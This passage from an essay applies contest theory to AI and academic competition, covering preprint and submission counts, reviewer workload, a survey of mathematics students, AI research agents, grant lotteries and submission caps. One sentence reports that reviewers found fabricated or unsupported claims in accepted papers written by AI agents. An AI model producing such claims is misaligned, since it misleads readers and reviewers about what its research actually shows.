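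In richer versions of the model, students with high test scores gain because they are sure of an offer and have more colleges to choose from, while those with low scores may do worse because the member colleges become more selective. The model also leaves out two possible benefits, better information and higher overall college attendance. Knight and Schiff cite a study by Jonathan Smith which found that students who sent more applications because of the Common Application were significantly more likely to enrol. If some of them would not otherwise have gone to college, and the colleges had room, then other students lost less than these students gained.

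The form seems to have helped poorer students less. After a college joined, the share of its students with Pell Grants (federal grants for students from low-income families) fell by 1 to 2.4 percentage points. A likely reason is that the form saved time but left application fees in place. A technology that saves everyone the same number of hours is less useful to contestants who lack money more than time.

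Overall, admissions tightened much less than in the invented example. Applications rose by 12 per cent and offers by 11, so an applicant's chance at a given college hardly changed on average. Colleges can make up for duplicate applications by making more offers, because a student can attend only one college. Journals are less able to do this, because authors normally send a paper to one journal at a time and rarely turn down an acceptance. An extra journal submission is therefore much more likely than an extra college application to displace somebody else's.

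But colleges became less able to compensate as the network grew. Knight and Schiff's estimates imply that a college joining when there were 700 members received 16 per cent more applications but made about 4 per cent more offers, and an applicant's chance of an offer fell by about 12 per cent. When there were 100 members, joining raised offers by more than it raised applications.

The Common Application was open to everyone who applied to its members, but an offer to selected students can have a very different effect. Research for Action describes a university that wrote to some students, encouraging them to apply and promising those it admitted four years without tuition or fees. The share who applied rose from 26 to 68 per cent, and the share who enrolled rose from 12 to 27 per cent. The promise of money probably mattered as much as the easier decision to apply, and these students may have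 taken places from others. They still kept a large gain because their rivals had not received the same letter.

### Grant proposals

The US National Science Foundation, which funds much American academic research, awards 96 per cent of its money through competitive review. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* (Roebber and Schultz, 2011) reports that the share of proposals the foundation funded fell from 27 per cent in 2002 to between 20 and 22 per cent in 2004–2008. The number of proposals had risen by 40 per cent since 2001.

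Scientists write 3.7 proposals for every grant when the success rate is 27 per cent, and 4.8 when it is 21 per cent. Better software would have had to cut the time needed for each proposal by 22 per cent to keep the total time per grant the same. These figures don't show whether it did. Roebber and Schultz attribute the additional proposals to more scientists competing for limited money and do not test whether proposals had become easier to write. The case shows that proposals can multiply much faster than awards, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of technology.

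Some of the additional work may not have been wasted. Reviewers' comments can improve a proposal for the next round, and planning a project can be useful even if nobody funds it. But a rejected proposal, unlike a rejected paper, is of little use to other researchers.

Roebber and Schultz also simulated a funding agency to find out when scientists gain by submitting as often as possible. Half of their scientists send one proposal a year and mostly stop while they hold a grant. The other half send one every six months, whether or not they hold a grant. When reviewers judge perfectly and the agency funds every good proposal, about 30 per cent of proposals succeed and the frequent submitters receive 77 per cent of the money. In another case, the agency aims to fund 15 per cent of proposals, two reviewers in five are careless or selfish, and a proposal normally needs every reviewer's approval.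 The frequent submitters then receive only 45 per cent of the money, despite sending more than twice as many proposals as the others.

So constant submission is not always the best strategy, and scientists who knew this might submit fewer proposals. In the simulation, that stops working once the agency can fund fewer than about 10 to 15 per cent of proposals, because submitting many then becomes the only way to keep a research group funded. The National Science Foundation's success rates of 20 to 22 per cent were above that range.

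## What does the evidence on AI and research show so far?

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have posted more papers, journals have received many more submissions, and editors have rejected more of them. We would expect this if everyone used AI to compete harder for the same places, but it could also happen if researchers now worked shorter hours, or if most of the extra papers came from people who did not compete before. Researchers have counted papers and rejections carefully but know much less about how many hours people work.

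### Output per researcher

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before journal review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). To identify AI users, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its wording with that of the originals. They counted a researcher as an AI user from the first month with an abstract that resembled the rewritten ones. They then compared that researcher's output with that of similar researchers who had no such abstract.

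AI users' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN, relative to the comparison group. These figures exclude core AI research fields, which were growing fast for other reasons.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected that dating adoption by a researcher's first flagged paper can create an apparent gain by itself. Suppose a researcher posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and AI never changes that. Suppose also that the detector flags one paper in five at random. The month of the first flag will contain 1.9 papers on average, because months with more papers are more likely to include a flagged one. The month before contains no flagged papers by definition, so it averages only 0.8. Later months average 1. Kusumegi and colleagues used the month before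 the first flag as their baseline, so in this example they would report a 25 per cent gain even though the researcher's average output had not changed.

Renault and colleagues repeated the analysis on arXiv data and found a gain of about 43 per cent. They then replaced the AI detector with rules unrelated to AI. Flagging abstracts that contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave a gain of about 45 per cent, and flagging papers at random gave about 35 per cent. The AI detector itself gave a gain of about 12 per cent even for 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

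Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied that the problem is real but too small to explain their result. Later output was still 13 to 20 per cent higher with the detector than with a random rule that flagged as many papers. Authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 also produced 17 to 25 per cent more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on how strict the detector was. The same comparison for years before ChatGPT showed no rise. A comparison with a control group that included future AI users gave an increase of 7 per cent, which the team regards as a lower bound.

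The dating problem alone would make this estimate a lower bound, but the true effect could be smaller if people took up AI when they had more results to write up anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the rise. A gain of 7 to 25 per cent seems a fair estimate for the tools of 2023 and early 2024. Later tools do much more than help with writing, so the effect today may be considerably larger. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites another study in which AI users were 15 per cent more productive in 2023 and 36 per cent more productive in 2024, though that study also inferred AI use from the text.

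Output grew less where it depended on more than writing. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined American research grants and estimated how much AI had contributed to each. At the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, grants with high AI use led to about 5 per cent more publications than grants with low use, but most of the extra papers were not highly cited. National Science Foundation grants showed no detectable difference.

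Even an exact figure for output would not show whether researchers gained. If AI cuts the time needed to write each paper by 30 per cent and researchers write 17 per cent more papers, their total hours fall by 18 per cent (0.7 × 1.17 = 0.82), so they keep more than half of the time saved. If AI cuts the time per paper by only 10 per cent, then with the same rise in output they work 5 per cent longer than before.

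### Submissions

The most detailed record from a single journal is *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews since January 2021 at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal that also published the paper. The journal received 42 per cent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The paper describes the earlier period as pre-ChatGPT, but about half of it came after ChatGPT's release, so the full increase is larger than 42 per cent if submissions had already begun to rise in 2023. The pandemic had earlier brought a rise of 20 per cent.

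Gartenberg and colleagues scored each abstract with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of submissions scoring below 15 per cent fell, while the number in every higher category grew. By February 2026, most submissions showed some use of AI. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI accounts for nearly all of the growth in submissions. The scores alone cannot establish this, because many authors who would have submitted anyway must have started writing with AI, and a score doesn't show whether a paper would have existed without it.

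Their test of authors' incentives bears more directly on the theory of contests. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. Gartenberg and colleagues matched 48 such schools with 48 others that had published similar amounts before 2005. After ChatGPT's release, the responsive schools' submissions to *Organization Science* rose by about 1.2 a year per school relative to their matches. Nearly all the extra submissions had AI scores above 15 per cent.

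We would expect this if schools that reward publications more strongly give staff more reason to turn saved time into papers. But the responsive schools may also have grown faster. Leaving out mainland China and Hong Kong, where the number of researchers rose fastest, cut the difference by a third and left it only weakly significant.

Other counts suggest that the rise is general and accelerating. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, a common system for handling submissions, received 33 per cent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This followed a rise of 17 per cent the year before, making 56 per cent over two years. Submissions grew by 81 per cent at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter, and by 20 per cent at those with more than 1,500. Dahl points out that low-effort AI papers aimed at journals with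 weak screening would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary growth in countries where research is expanding. Part of the difference is probably also statistical, because the journals with very few submissions in 2025 include some that were new or had a bad year, and these would have grown quickly anyway.

Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose by 75 per cent between 2023 and 2025. This is weaker evidence about the effect of AI tools on research output, because the number of people doing AI research also grew rapidly in those years.

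### Does good writing still indicate a good paper?

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether writing had lost its value as a signal. They measured complexity with a standard formula that rates text with longer words and sentences as harder to read. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among preprints with signs of AI, those with more complex prose were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, another AI conference, showed the same reversal.

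This resembles the freelance market, where tailored proposals stopped predicting good work. But at *Organization Science*, abstracts with higher AI scores were harder to read (the correlation between AI score and readability was −0.4). Complex prose may therefore indicate how much of the writing an author handed over to AI, and an editor could reasonably count it against a paper.

Gartenberg and colleagues interpret the same formula in the opposite way, treating text that is hard to read as bad writing. At their journal, a more readable abstract slightly reduced the chance of rejection without review. By their measures, AI made prose worse, with more jargon and longer words, though also with fewer hedges and more specific statements. Theories in which AI makes polished prose easy to produce may therefore describe this journal poorly, at least for papers that AI largely wrote. However, a formula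 based on word and sentence length is a crude guide to clarity, and most of these submissions were written with older models than today's.

The number of papers on a researcher's CV is a signal too. Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, a later essay by the same team, argues that universities could rely on publication counts as long as a paper in a top journal took years of work, because the counts were then a real, if imperfect, signal. In mathematics, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, and they no longer want hiring committees to treat papers alone as decisive evidence of ability.

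### Has the bar risen?

A journal's acceptance rate can fall without its standards rising. If a journal accepts 10 of 100 papers and then receives 42 more that no editor would publish, its acceptance rate drops to 7 per cent, but a good paper has the same chance of acceptance as before.

On ScholarOne, editors rejected 1.69 papers without review for every paper they accepted in 2022, and 2.49 in 2025. Over that period, rejections without review grew by 72 per cent and all decisions by 43 per cent. These figures imply that the share of papers accepted fell by about 18 per cent, but the number accepted rose by about 17 per cent, so the number of places across the whole system was not fixed. The standard for acceptance must have risen if the additional submissions were as good as the old ones. It must have fallen if they were all weak, because editors would then have accepted more papers from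 the same supply of good ones.

The results at *Organization Science* help to show which papers the editors turned away. They cover first submissions after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 44% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 39% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 57% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 70% | 3.2% |

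Papers with a score above 30 per cent made up a quarter of submissions but received only 55 of the 485 invitations to revise. They took too few of the places to have raised the bar much for everyone else, and most seem to have done little but add to the editors' work. Papers with a score between 15 and 30 per cent did at least as well as those with almost no AI writing, although the small difference could be chance. If AI has raised the bar at this journal, it has probably done so through papers like these, whose authors used AI but did most of the writing themselves.

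Heavy AI use also seems to indicate a weak submission more than it harms a good one. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, those with more AI writing fared no worse. Editors probably rejected heavily AI-written papers for other faults, without knowing that AI had written the text.

Ellison used journals' records of each round of revision to show that economics journals had become more demanding, and Card and DellaVigna measured the length of articles. The same measures for papers since 2022 would be much better evidence of higher standards than rejection rates are. A journal like this one also takes a long time to accept papers, so not all the papers from 2025 and 2026 have appeared in print yet. The vast majority of the articles the journal has published so far have AI scores below 15 per cent.

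Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9 per cent of the 412 rejected papers with a score above 70 per cent were published in another journal, compared with 0.8 per cent of rejected papers with a score below 15 per cent. But 1.9 per cent is only about eight papers, and none appeared in a selective journal.

### The cost of evaluation

Evaluating submissions clearly takes more work than it used to. *Organization Science* increased its deputy editors, who screen new submissions, from six to eleven, and its senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. These editors are volunteers, so the time they spend on the extra submissions does not appear in the journal's accounts, but they could have spent it on their own research.

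Reviewers have also become harder to find. The *2026 Future of Peer Review Report* from Silverchair, which runs ScholarOne, found that editors now send 4.5 invitations for every review they obtain, nearly twice as many as in 2018. For every 100 invitations, they wait a total of 407 days for people who decline or never answer. This adds about 18 days per review if editors invite one person at a time. The pool of reviewers grew by 54 per cent between 2018 and 2025, so the difficulty is not simply a shortage of people. The problem began years before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be its only cause.

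AI may be saving reviewers time. In Silverchair's survey, 53 per cent of reviewers said they use it for some part of the work. More than 30 per cent of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show signs of AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that those with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. AI use in reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignore such reviews and rely on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. If so, some of the time reviewers save becomes extra work for editors, and authors get fewer useful comments.

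### Hours, money and morale

Neither Kusumegi and colleagues nor Gartenberg and colleagues measured how long researchers work. Submission counts are a poor substitute, because a paper that took two weeks counts the same as one that took two years. The nearest evidence on effort is a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT. In the autumn of 2026 they collected anonymous answers from 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 universities.

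In a survey reported in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), about 70 per cent of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since the middle of July, and 9 per cent said more likely. Seventy-six per cent expected AI to make a permanent post harder to get, and 7 per cent expected it to make one easier to get. Seventy-seven per cent felt less motivated to do research, and 10 per cent felt more motivated. Fifty-five per cent disliked using AI for research, and 31 per cent liked it.

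According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the MIT mathematics department survey, more than 60 per cent of those who use AI in their research buy a subscription with their own money. About 17 per cent of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, or $2,400 a year out of a student's or postdoc's income. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Paying for a tool one dislikes in order to keep up with rivals is close to the arms race the theory describes. But the survey does not show whether these users also work longer hours, and a subscription that replaced several evenings of work a month could still leave its buyer better off.

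Some respondents described harms that a count of papers would not show. They had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work at conferences or list open questions at the end of a paper, for fear that someone with AI would solve the problems first. One research group shared a problem it had worked on for months with a visitor, and they agreed to solve it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor sent the group's leader a complete proof written by AI. This closely resembles the taking that Glode and Ordoñez describe, in which a better tool makes other people's ideas easier to exploit. Other respondents reported that supervisors answered their questions by advising them to ask AI, or sent them AI-written proofs to check.

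The sample was not random. The survey started as a questionnaire for one department and then spread, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to answer. Expecting a harder job market is also different from facing one. Still, the survey shows how researchers' welfare could fall without any change in hours, if solving problems oneself is part of the reward for an academic career and AI takes that away.

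### Is the gain uniform?

Estimates of output suggest that AI helps some researchers more than others, whereas much of the theory assumes that it helps all contestants by the same factor. In the original study by Kusumegi and colleagues, researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43 per cent on arXiv and 89 per cent on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increases were 24 to 46 per cent. The weakness in dating adoption affects all of these figures, but it would explain the difference between groups only if the detector flagged one group's papers more often. This could happen, for example, if researchers who write in a second language use AI to edit more of their text.

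These authors have produced more papers but have not gained more places, at least at *Organization Science*. Editors there rejected papers without review about 32 percentage points more often when the whole team was based in countries where English is not the main language, comparing papers with similar readability and AI scores. The gap was no smaller for teams that used more AI. It may have little to do with language, since it could also reflect topics, methods or training. AI may therefore have helped these authors write papers on more equal terms without giving them more equal access to the journal. In the raffle, by contrast, a contestant who makes tickets more easily also wins more often.

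Adoption also differs between fields. Liang, Manning, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1.1 million papers up to September 2024 and estimated that the share of AI-modified text reached 22 per cent in computer science but at most 9 per cent in mathematics. This difference matters little for journal publication, because mathematicians and computer scientists rarely compete for space in the same journals. It matters more when a university or funder compares researchers across fields by how much they publish.

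Access to the strongest tools may now matter more than language. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites a survey of 1,260 social scientists by the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. More than 80 per cent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. Social science may be near the stage where everyone has chatbots and nobody gains an advantage from them, but it was still near the start with coding agents, where the raffle predicts large gains for a few. DeepTech reports that OpenAI plans to offer free access to up to 200,000 researchers. Wider access would shrink the advantage of those who can afford $200 a month, but it would also bring the contest closer to the stage where the gain disappears.

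### What the extra papers contain

How useful the extra papers appear depends heavily on who judges them and what the judges examine. In the experiment with 936 agents, the AI studies were more rigorous but less novel than human preprints. In other tests, reading a paper gave very different results from checking the work behind it.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three agents each write three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, 117 papers in all. When an automated reviewer read only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored about as well as the average human submission to ICLR in 2025. When reviewers also examined the code and results, the agents' papers were far worse than human work, and none met the standard of a leading conference. A journal that judged only the text would therefore have overrated these papers.

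Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' two papers. According to R&D World, they gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both rejections. They criticised weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and prose that was very hard to follow. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question, but they are also well placed to judge it.

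*ScientistTwo* (September 2026) describes a newer system that did much better. Two automated reviewers rated its papers good enough for acceptance at top AI conferences, though below the papers those conferences select as highlights. Some of the improvement is probably real, since research agents were advancing quickly. But automated reviewers had already overrated earlier agents' manuscripts, so nobody can tell from these scores how much is real.

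Agents seem strongest at the mechanical part of research. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave agents a question that many teams of social scientists had already analysed. The agents tried about three times as many versions of the analysis as people did, and their estimates mostly fell within the human teams' range. This suggests that AI can provide reliable robustness checks with little effort. AI also makes it easier to search for a version that gives the desired result. However, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of such tests, reports that agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do, and that human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted AI papers.

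Mathematics is different, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the AI model Claude proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. Their proof also settles the original Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. It runs to about 17 million lines of code, and mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started writing a version that people can read. The proof is a major gain for society and shows how valuable research output can be.

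Mathematicians did not necessarily gain. In contest theory, a tool belongs to the contestants, but AI companies can now use theirs to prove new theorems and win the credit themselves. One survey respondent said that several of a collaborator's papers had become unpublishable after this year's announcements. Society may lose little or nothing, because readers still have the theorems, but the collaborator loses months of work. More than half of the respondents said they would rather leave mathematics than spend their careers explaining proofs that AI had found.

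### How to measure dissipation directly

To see whether AI changes dissipation, a study has to measure researchers' hours and money and give the tool to everyone in a contest. Comparing contestants who have the tool with those who don't would be misleading. In the raffle with ten contestants, a trial that gave five of them a tool to halve the cost of a ticket would find a benefit of 4 per person, but once all ten had the tool, they would be no better off than before.

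A research funder could avoid the mistake by randomly assigning access to AI across its calls for proposals. Suppose it runs 60 similar calls a year. It could give free access to an advanced research agent to all eligible researchers in 20 calls, half of them in another 20, and none in the remaining 20. All eligible researchers, including those who decide not to apply, would record each week how many hours they spent on the call and how much they paid for tools. Comparing the calls with full access to those with none would show how access affects contestants as a group. The calls with half access would show how large the advantage of early users is, and how much of it comes from other people's losses.

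The funder would also need to know the value of a grant in hours, which it could estimate by asking applicants how much extra work they would do for a slightly better chance. Someone who would work at most 10 more hours to raise their chance by one percentage point values a grant at 1,000 hours. If a call offers 20 such grants and 200 people each spend 80 hours on a proposal, they spend 16,000 hours on prizes worth 20,000 hours, so dissipation is 80 per cent. If the tool halves the hours per proposal, dissipation falls to 40 per cent when the same 200 people apply, but stays at 80 per cent when 400 do. Someone who measured only the time per proposal would see the same 50 per cent saving in both cases.

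The results would also help to choose between the theories. If only ratios of output matter, contestants with the tool should keep the same amount as before. They should keep less if luck adds to output, and more if proposals are already close to a ceiling.

To separate a higher bar from weaker competition, the funder could slip some proposals from earlier years, recent enough not to look dated, into the reviewers' piles. If reviewers rated these as less worthy of money in the calls where everyone had the tool, the bar would have risen. Reviewers would also record their hours, and someone would have to follow the funded and unfunded projects for several years to find out whether the tool had led to better research or better choices.

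*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a large experiment in which researchers sent AI-written comments to randomly chosen authors with arXiv preprints from the first half of 2024. Authors soon revised 4.4 per cent of these preprints, compared with 3.9 per cent of those whose authors were not sent comments. Because the experiment gave help to individual authors, it cannot show what happens when all their competitors get it too.

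Many researchers would buy access to a popular tool themselves, which would make the comparison between calls less clear. A funder would therefore have to use an agent that is still expensive or unusual. The funder would also have to limit each call to a fixed list of people. Otherwise, researchers without the tool could move to calls where fewer rivals had it.

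## Which rules let more of the gain survive?

Some rules reduce the effort a contest uses up, whatever tools the contestants have. Others let contestants keep the time a new tool saves. A rule can do the first without the second, as partial lotteries do.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, winners are drawn at random from the applications that reviewers judge good enough. Take the journal with 1,000 potential authors, whose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 100 places worth 100 each. If the editor draws 100 papers from the best 400, each of the 400 has a one in four chance of a place, so it is worth 25. The weakest author to qualify has an ability of 0.6 and will spend up to 25, so the bar is 0.6 × 25 = 15.

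| Papers in the draw | Bar | Share of the prizes spent | Winners' average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 100 (no draw needed) | 90 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Best 400 | 15 | 77% | 0.80 |
| Best 700 | 4.3 | 52% | 0.65 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

If a tool then doubles everyone's productivity, the bar for the best 400 rises from 15 to 30 and authors spend as much as before. With or without the tool, the draw lets them keep 23 per cent of the prizes instead of 5. It also lowers the quality of what the journal prints, because each paper only has to reach 15 instead of 90. A funder would lose less from a draw, since it doesn't want the proposals for their own sake.

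*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models competition for grants. Researchers' ideas differ in scientific value, and it is easier to write a strong proposal for a better idea. Writing proposals takes time away from science. In the baseline case, weak ideas are common and strong ones are rare. If reviewers judge perfectly, the paper's formulas give these results, with the best possible project worth 100.

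| Share of researchers funded | Value of the average funded project | Science lost to proposals, per award | The same if a grant also brings a career reward of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66 | 38 | 58 |
| 15% | 81 | 63 | 85 |
| 5% | 89 | 78 | 102 |

As at the journal, the weakest winner's break-even point determines how strong a winning proposal has to be, so when few people win, the work of writing proposals uses up nearly all the value of the grants. The career reward for winning makes people work harder on their proposals without adding any science, so the last two rows show a net loss. Reviewers' mistakes reduce this waste, because they make it less worthwhile to perfect a strong proposal.

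The amount lost does not depend on how easy proposals are to write. Gross and Bergstrom mention two attempts to make applying easier. In 2012 two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two calls a year with a single two-stage one, partly to reduce applicants' work. Total workload hardly fell, and the divisions later dropped the scheme. In 2014 Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form, and researchers spent more time on their proposals than before. Some of the increase may have come from learning the new form. Still, a shorter form is much like a tool that saves every applicant the same work, and in this case applicants saved no time overall.

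With a draw, the science gained per award depends on the share of researchers who qualify, not the number who win. If 45 per cent qualify and 5 per cent win, the average award supports science worth 66 at a loss of 38, for a net gain of 28. In an ordinary competition for the same grants, the net gain is 11. The advantage of a draw is largest when there are many more good projects than grants, and it disappears when the funder can pay for every good project.

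On the same figures, a draw open to everyone, with no proposals, would gain 50 per award. This assumes that nobody else enters, but an open draw for research money would attract people with no serious project. Some quality threshold is therefore necessary, and even then the draw may attract more applicants.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has tested a partial lottery since 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a draw decides among those that pass. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Nature*, applications rose by about 70 per cent, and the share from Asian applicants rose from 13 to 19 per cent. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* (2026) gives a funding rate of 27 per cent for rounds of about 900 applications, or roughly 243 awards.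 In the 2025–26 round the British Academy funded 19 per cent of applications, making 244 awards from more than 1,200, so the newcomers lowered everyone else's chances. This need not mean more waste, since in the journal example four times as many authors write papers but spend less in total. Nobody seems to have measured how long the applicants worked.

冯 (2026), in *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, reports that more than a dozen funders have used or tested lotteries for grants ranging from a few thousand dollars to over a million. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws only among proposals near the funding line that its reviewers cannot tell apart. A foundation in Hamburg draws first, to decide who may submit a full application. According to 虎嗅网, this cut the estimated cost of review by about 68 per cent, and women's share of the awards rose from 38 to about 47 per cent. Unlike a draw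 at the end, drawing first also spares unsuccessful applicants the work of a full application.

Some philosophers of science object to awarding grants by draw because a project's value depends on how it fits with existing methods and open problems, which experts can weigh. Funders reply that in most of these draws experts have already judged every proposal, and that experts' finer distinctions are unreliable. In a 2018 study, 43 reviewers who scored the same 25 medical research proposals hardly agreed. The philosophers' objection is stronger against draws held before expert review.

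A lottery can also make people work harder. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* shows this for identical contestants whose effort the funder can measure exactly. Suppose a prize is worth 100, one person in ten can win, and an effort of e costs e². If the prizes go to the best performers, a tenth of people put in an effort of 10, which costs them the full 100, and the rest stay out. If the funder instead draws winners at random from everyone whose effort reaches 3.16, everyone reaches it at a cost of 10, which is the value of a one in ten chance of winning. The total cost is the same, but total effort more than triples. Contestants gain nothing on average in either case, so a funder that wants to spare applicants must keep the threshold low. When the funder measures effort poorly, choosing the best performers produces the most effort, and a draw reduces it. Funders have mostly turned to lotteries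 because reviewers cannot separate the proposals, and in that situation a draw should save applicants time.

### Coarser grades

In the journal example, no author is worse off when the editor replaces the competition with a lottery among the best 400. The most able author used to spend 90 on a place worth 100 and now spends 15 on a chance worth 25, so keeps 10 in both cases. This result depends on how ability is distributed, as did the result when Hoppe and colleagues compared signalling with a lottery.

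| Spread of ability | Ablest author keeps if the best 100 win | Ablest author keeps if 100 of the best 400 win |
|---|---|---|
| High ability is common | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Every level equally common | 10 | 10 |
| High ability is rare | 31.6 | 15.8 |

Even the most able people prefer a lottery when many others are nearly as able, because competing takes so much effort. They lose from a lottery if they are far ahead, since they could have won with little effort and now have to share their advantage.

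Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, proved a general version for exams that decide university places. The authority pools a range of results by giving everyone in it the same score, and these students draw lots for the corresponding places. Pooling a single range benefits every student if and only if it benefits the most able student in that range. That student is certain to benefit, whatever the places are worth, if ability within the range is at least as concentrated towards the top as if it were spread evenly.

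One study used Turkish data on exam results, resits, private tuition and choice of school to estimate students' abilities, the value of places and the cost of preparation. In a simulation, pooling roughly the bottom 63 per cent of students raised average welfare by 32 per cent. Students in the pool gained 83 per cent on average because they no longer had to prepare, and those above it were as well off as before. A tool that made preparation easier would not affect the pooled students, because they would have no reason to use it.

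The researchers also tested the policy in a laboratory, where 602 people chose how much to spend on virtual study materials. Total welfare rose by 18.9 per cent, close to the predicted 20. High-ability participants did 1.7 per cent worse, although the theory predicted no change for them. Some of those just above the pool chose to spend nothing and take the draw, perhaps because they liked leaving the outcome to chance.

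Pooling gives up whatever society gained from matching students to universities within the range. In the Turkish estimates, the value of a place rises steeply only at the very top, so students lose little from a draw lower down. But Krishna and colleagues count only students' welfare, not losses to universities or employers. They also treat preparation as useless, which is more plausible for cramming than for research. In their basic model, students agree on which universities are best and can choose their score exactly. Pooling still left every student better off in a richer simulation that included luck in the exam and the chance to resit.

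A PhD programme could similarly group test scores or grades into broad bands, but applicants who could no longer gain from a higher grade would compete harder on letters, statements and papers. Pooling one measure might therefore only move the effort elsewhere. The case for pooling is strongest when a single score decides the outcome, or when reviewers give just one overall grade, as many funders' panels do.

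### Caps on submissions

Where a tool leads people to submit more, a cap on submissions can preserve the whole gain. In the first imaginary journal example, AI cut the work on a paper from 20 weeks to 10, and all 100 researchers responded by writing two papers. If the journal allows each researcher only one submission, they work 10 weeks for the same one-in-five chance of acceptance and keep the 10 weeks they saved. Referees also avoid reviewing the 100 extra papers.

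In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health introduced a cap of six applications per principal investigator per calendar year (NIH, 2025). NIH cites evidence that AI tools had allowed investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It also says that relatively few investigators average more than six a year, so the cap will affect few people. The cap therefore protects reviewers from extreme cases, but someone who used to send two applications can still send four, and increases of this kind use up the time AI saves the ordinary researcher. To preserve that time, a cap has to be close to the number of applications people submitted before AI tools arrived.

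Such a tight cap may do little harm to sorting. Suppose each of 100 authors has two papers, the quality of each paper is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and referees accept the best 20 papers submitted, without error. If authors submit both papers, the accepted papers have an average quality of 0.95. If each author may submit only one and knows which is better, the average is 0.948, and referees read half as many papers. If authors cannot tell which of their papers is better, the average drops to 0.90. So a cap relies on authors' judgement of their own work, and it does more harm in a field where a few people write most of the best papers.

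Some computer-science conferences already limit the number of papers per author. Journal editors in political science, communication and sociology discussed the idea at a meeting in Florence, which led to a working paper that Munger summarises in *Peer Review 2027*. The working paper mentions limits on how many papers an author may have under review at once or submit in a year, but does not yet endorse them because of the harm they could do to science. Joint work is one difficulty. If a paper counts against every author's limit, a supervisor with eight students must choose between them, and if it counts only against the first author's, team members can take turns being first author.

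Funders more often limit applications per institution than per person. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, describes a British doctoral training scheme that allowed each research organisation to lead only one application. A university with ten interested teams then has to hold its own competition. The university may use a simpler procedure, which would save some work, but a British review of the subject found anecdotal evidence that universities can be inexperienced at selection and choose badly. Limits on resubmitting rejected proposals are also fairly common.

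The main weakness of any cap on submissions is that researchers can compete away the time they save by putting it into the papers they are allowed to submit. Readers and referees would still prefer that to a second paper, as long as the time went into the research and not the presentation.

### Submission fees

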